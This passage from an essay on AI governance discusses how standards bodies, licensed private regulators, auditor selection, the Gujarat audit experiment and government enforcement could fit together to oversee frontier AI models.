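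This gives a committee something other than a company's own policy to start from. It also suits people with little time, since a researcher with five hours a week could send NIST a detailed comment on capability testing in a month, without paying a fee or joining a mirror committee. She would have no say in what happened to her comment later, though. Other governments might also hesitate to start from an American agency's text, especially if they suspect it favours American companies, so work that goes faster in the United States may go slower at the international standards bodies in Geneva.

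A committee that adopts an outside test has to decide what happens when the test changes. ISO and IEC distinguish dated references, which point to one edition of a document, from undated ones, which point to the latest edition. Suppose a standard requires developers to pass the 2026 edition of a benchmark. By 2028 every new model may pass it easily. If the standard requires the latest edition instead, the test stays demanding, but the consortium that owns the test can make the standard stricter or weaker without any country voting.

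An undated reference shifts some influence from countries to experts, so it matters who pays the experts. MLCommons' members include many of the companies whose products it tests. A committee could ask for public notice of each change, a period for objections, and a right to return to the previous edition.

These groups can make a standard better informed, quicker to write and slightly more open, but they can't punish anyone. Their work is therefore most useful where another body can, such as the European Commission in Europe.

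### Markets for private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that government staff would struggle to keep up with AI, but that governments should still decide what the public is owed.

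The government would first set an outcome, such as that no more than 10 in 10,000 dangerous requests get past a model's filter. Private regulators would then apply for licences by showing that their methods could achieve it. One might attack the filters every week, while another might monitor how people used the model. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government would check the regulators' results and fine them or withdraw their licences if they fell short.

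Competition would reward a regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. A private regulator could also pay much higher salaries than a ministry and change its tests quickly. Legislators would still decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that neither a lab nor a standards committee has a good claim to make. In theory, this arrangement is the best answer to the conflict between expertise and legitimacy.

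This arrangement relies heavily on the government's ability to measure the outcome. That would work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for a regulator to count accidents per million miles. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to count, so the government would have to use a substitute, such as the filter's failure rate. A private regulator would then have reason to improve that number whether or not the danger fell. It might block the phrasings used in the official test and miss others.

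A California bill, SB 813, borrowed parts of the idea. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. If a certificate might save a developer $500 million in lawsuits, the developer could pay a lenient certifier many times the normal fee and still save money. Victims could then lose their claims because of a decision they had no part in.

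Illinois has done more to create demand for audits than SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws Newsom eventually signed. Tam reports that the state will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A developer that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid strict ones. Even without bribery, an auditor that fails a client loses the contract, other developers hear about it, and after a few years the lenient firms have most of the business. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem because their customers were the banks selling the securities being rated. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, although poor statistical models and a falling housing market also contributed.

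Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists sent engineers to repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did.

The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The state assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and engineers rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of Responsible Care or ISO 14001, because the factories were chosen at random. But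 the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Rechecking has to be fairly frequent to deter dishonest audits. Suppose an audit firm will earn $2 million a year from a lab for five years if it reports favourably, and nothing if it reports a serious failure. Reporting a failure would then cost it $10 million. Suppose also that a regulator rechecks 10% of audits, always finds any hidden failure in those, and then withdraws a licence worth $50 million. Hiding a failure would cost the firm $5 million on average, so it would do better to lie. The expected penalty exceeds $10 million only if the regulator rechecks more than 20% of audits. If the state chose and paid the auditor, honesty would cost the firm little or nothing, and much less rechecking would be enough.

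Applying the Gujarat remedies to frontier AI would be harder than applying them to factories.

| Remedy | How it helps | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the auditor | A lab can't reward leniency with more work | Few organisations can test the newest models, and some have worked for the labs |
| A common fund pays the auditor | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one lab | Somebody has to make every lab contribute |
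| A second team repeats some tests | False reports become risky | The team needs the same access, and two skilled teams can honestly get different results |
| The regulator can withdraw a licence | A dishonest auditor loses future business | With only two or three auditors, the regulator may not dare to use this power |
| Auditors publish their findings | Customers and critics can compare auditors | Some details would help attackers |

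The shortage of auditors is probably the most serious of these difficulties, since random assignment makes little difference if there are only two firms. Governments could enlarge the pool by paying to train evaluators or by letting public institutes such as CAISI do some of the auditing.

The remedies also need an independent authority that can license, assign and punish auditors. AB 1405's register removes some unsuitable firms, but if a developer can still pick from the list, the most lenient firm has an advantage. SAFA's planned auditor qualifications have the same weakness, and the labs would also control the body that decides who is qualified to inspect them.

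### How the pieces could fit together

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging, layered international system in which standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance. The arrangements above could fill those layers because each has different strengths.

The British researcher's rule, for example, would require developers to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. SC 42 could write the requirement from a preliminary draft like NIST's, and a specialist body could keep the list of tests current. A public authority could assign a licensed auditor to run the tests and pay the auditor from a common fund. A regulator like the European Commission could then stop the release or fine a developer that refused the tests.

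This arrangement would give safety experts control over the tests, where they know most, and let people whom voters can remove decide how much risk is acceptable. It would also be slow to set up and easy to weaken. If the labs dominate the specialist body, the tests will be easy, and a regulator without technical staff will be unable to judge between experts who disagree.

Governments can also misuse the power to stop a model or use it clumsily. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models after reports that someone had got around a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to Biometric Update, the order raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could review it. A regulator that can halt a model should have to give reasons to somebody,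 as FINRA must when it expels a broker.

Auditors can't test a model that nobody has told them about, so a lab could avoid most of this system by keeping its best model for its own staff. The AI Act partly solves this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training is complete. But the duty covers only models meant for the European market. To cover the rest, a government would need a law requiring labs to report large training runs wherever they intend to use the result.
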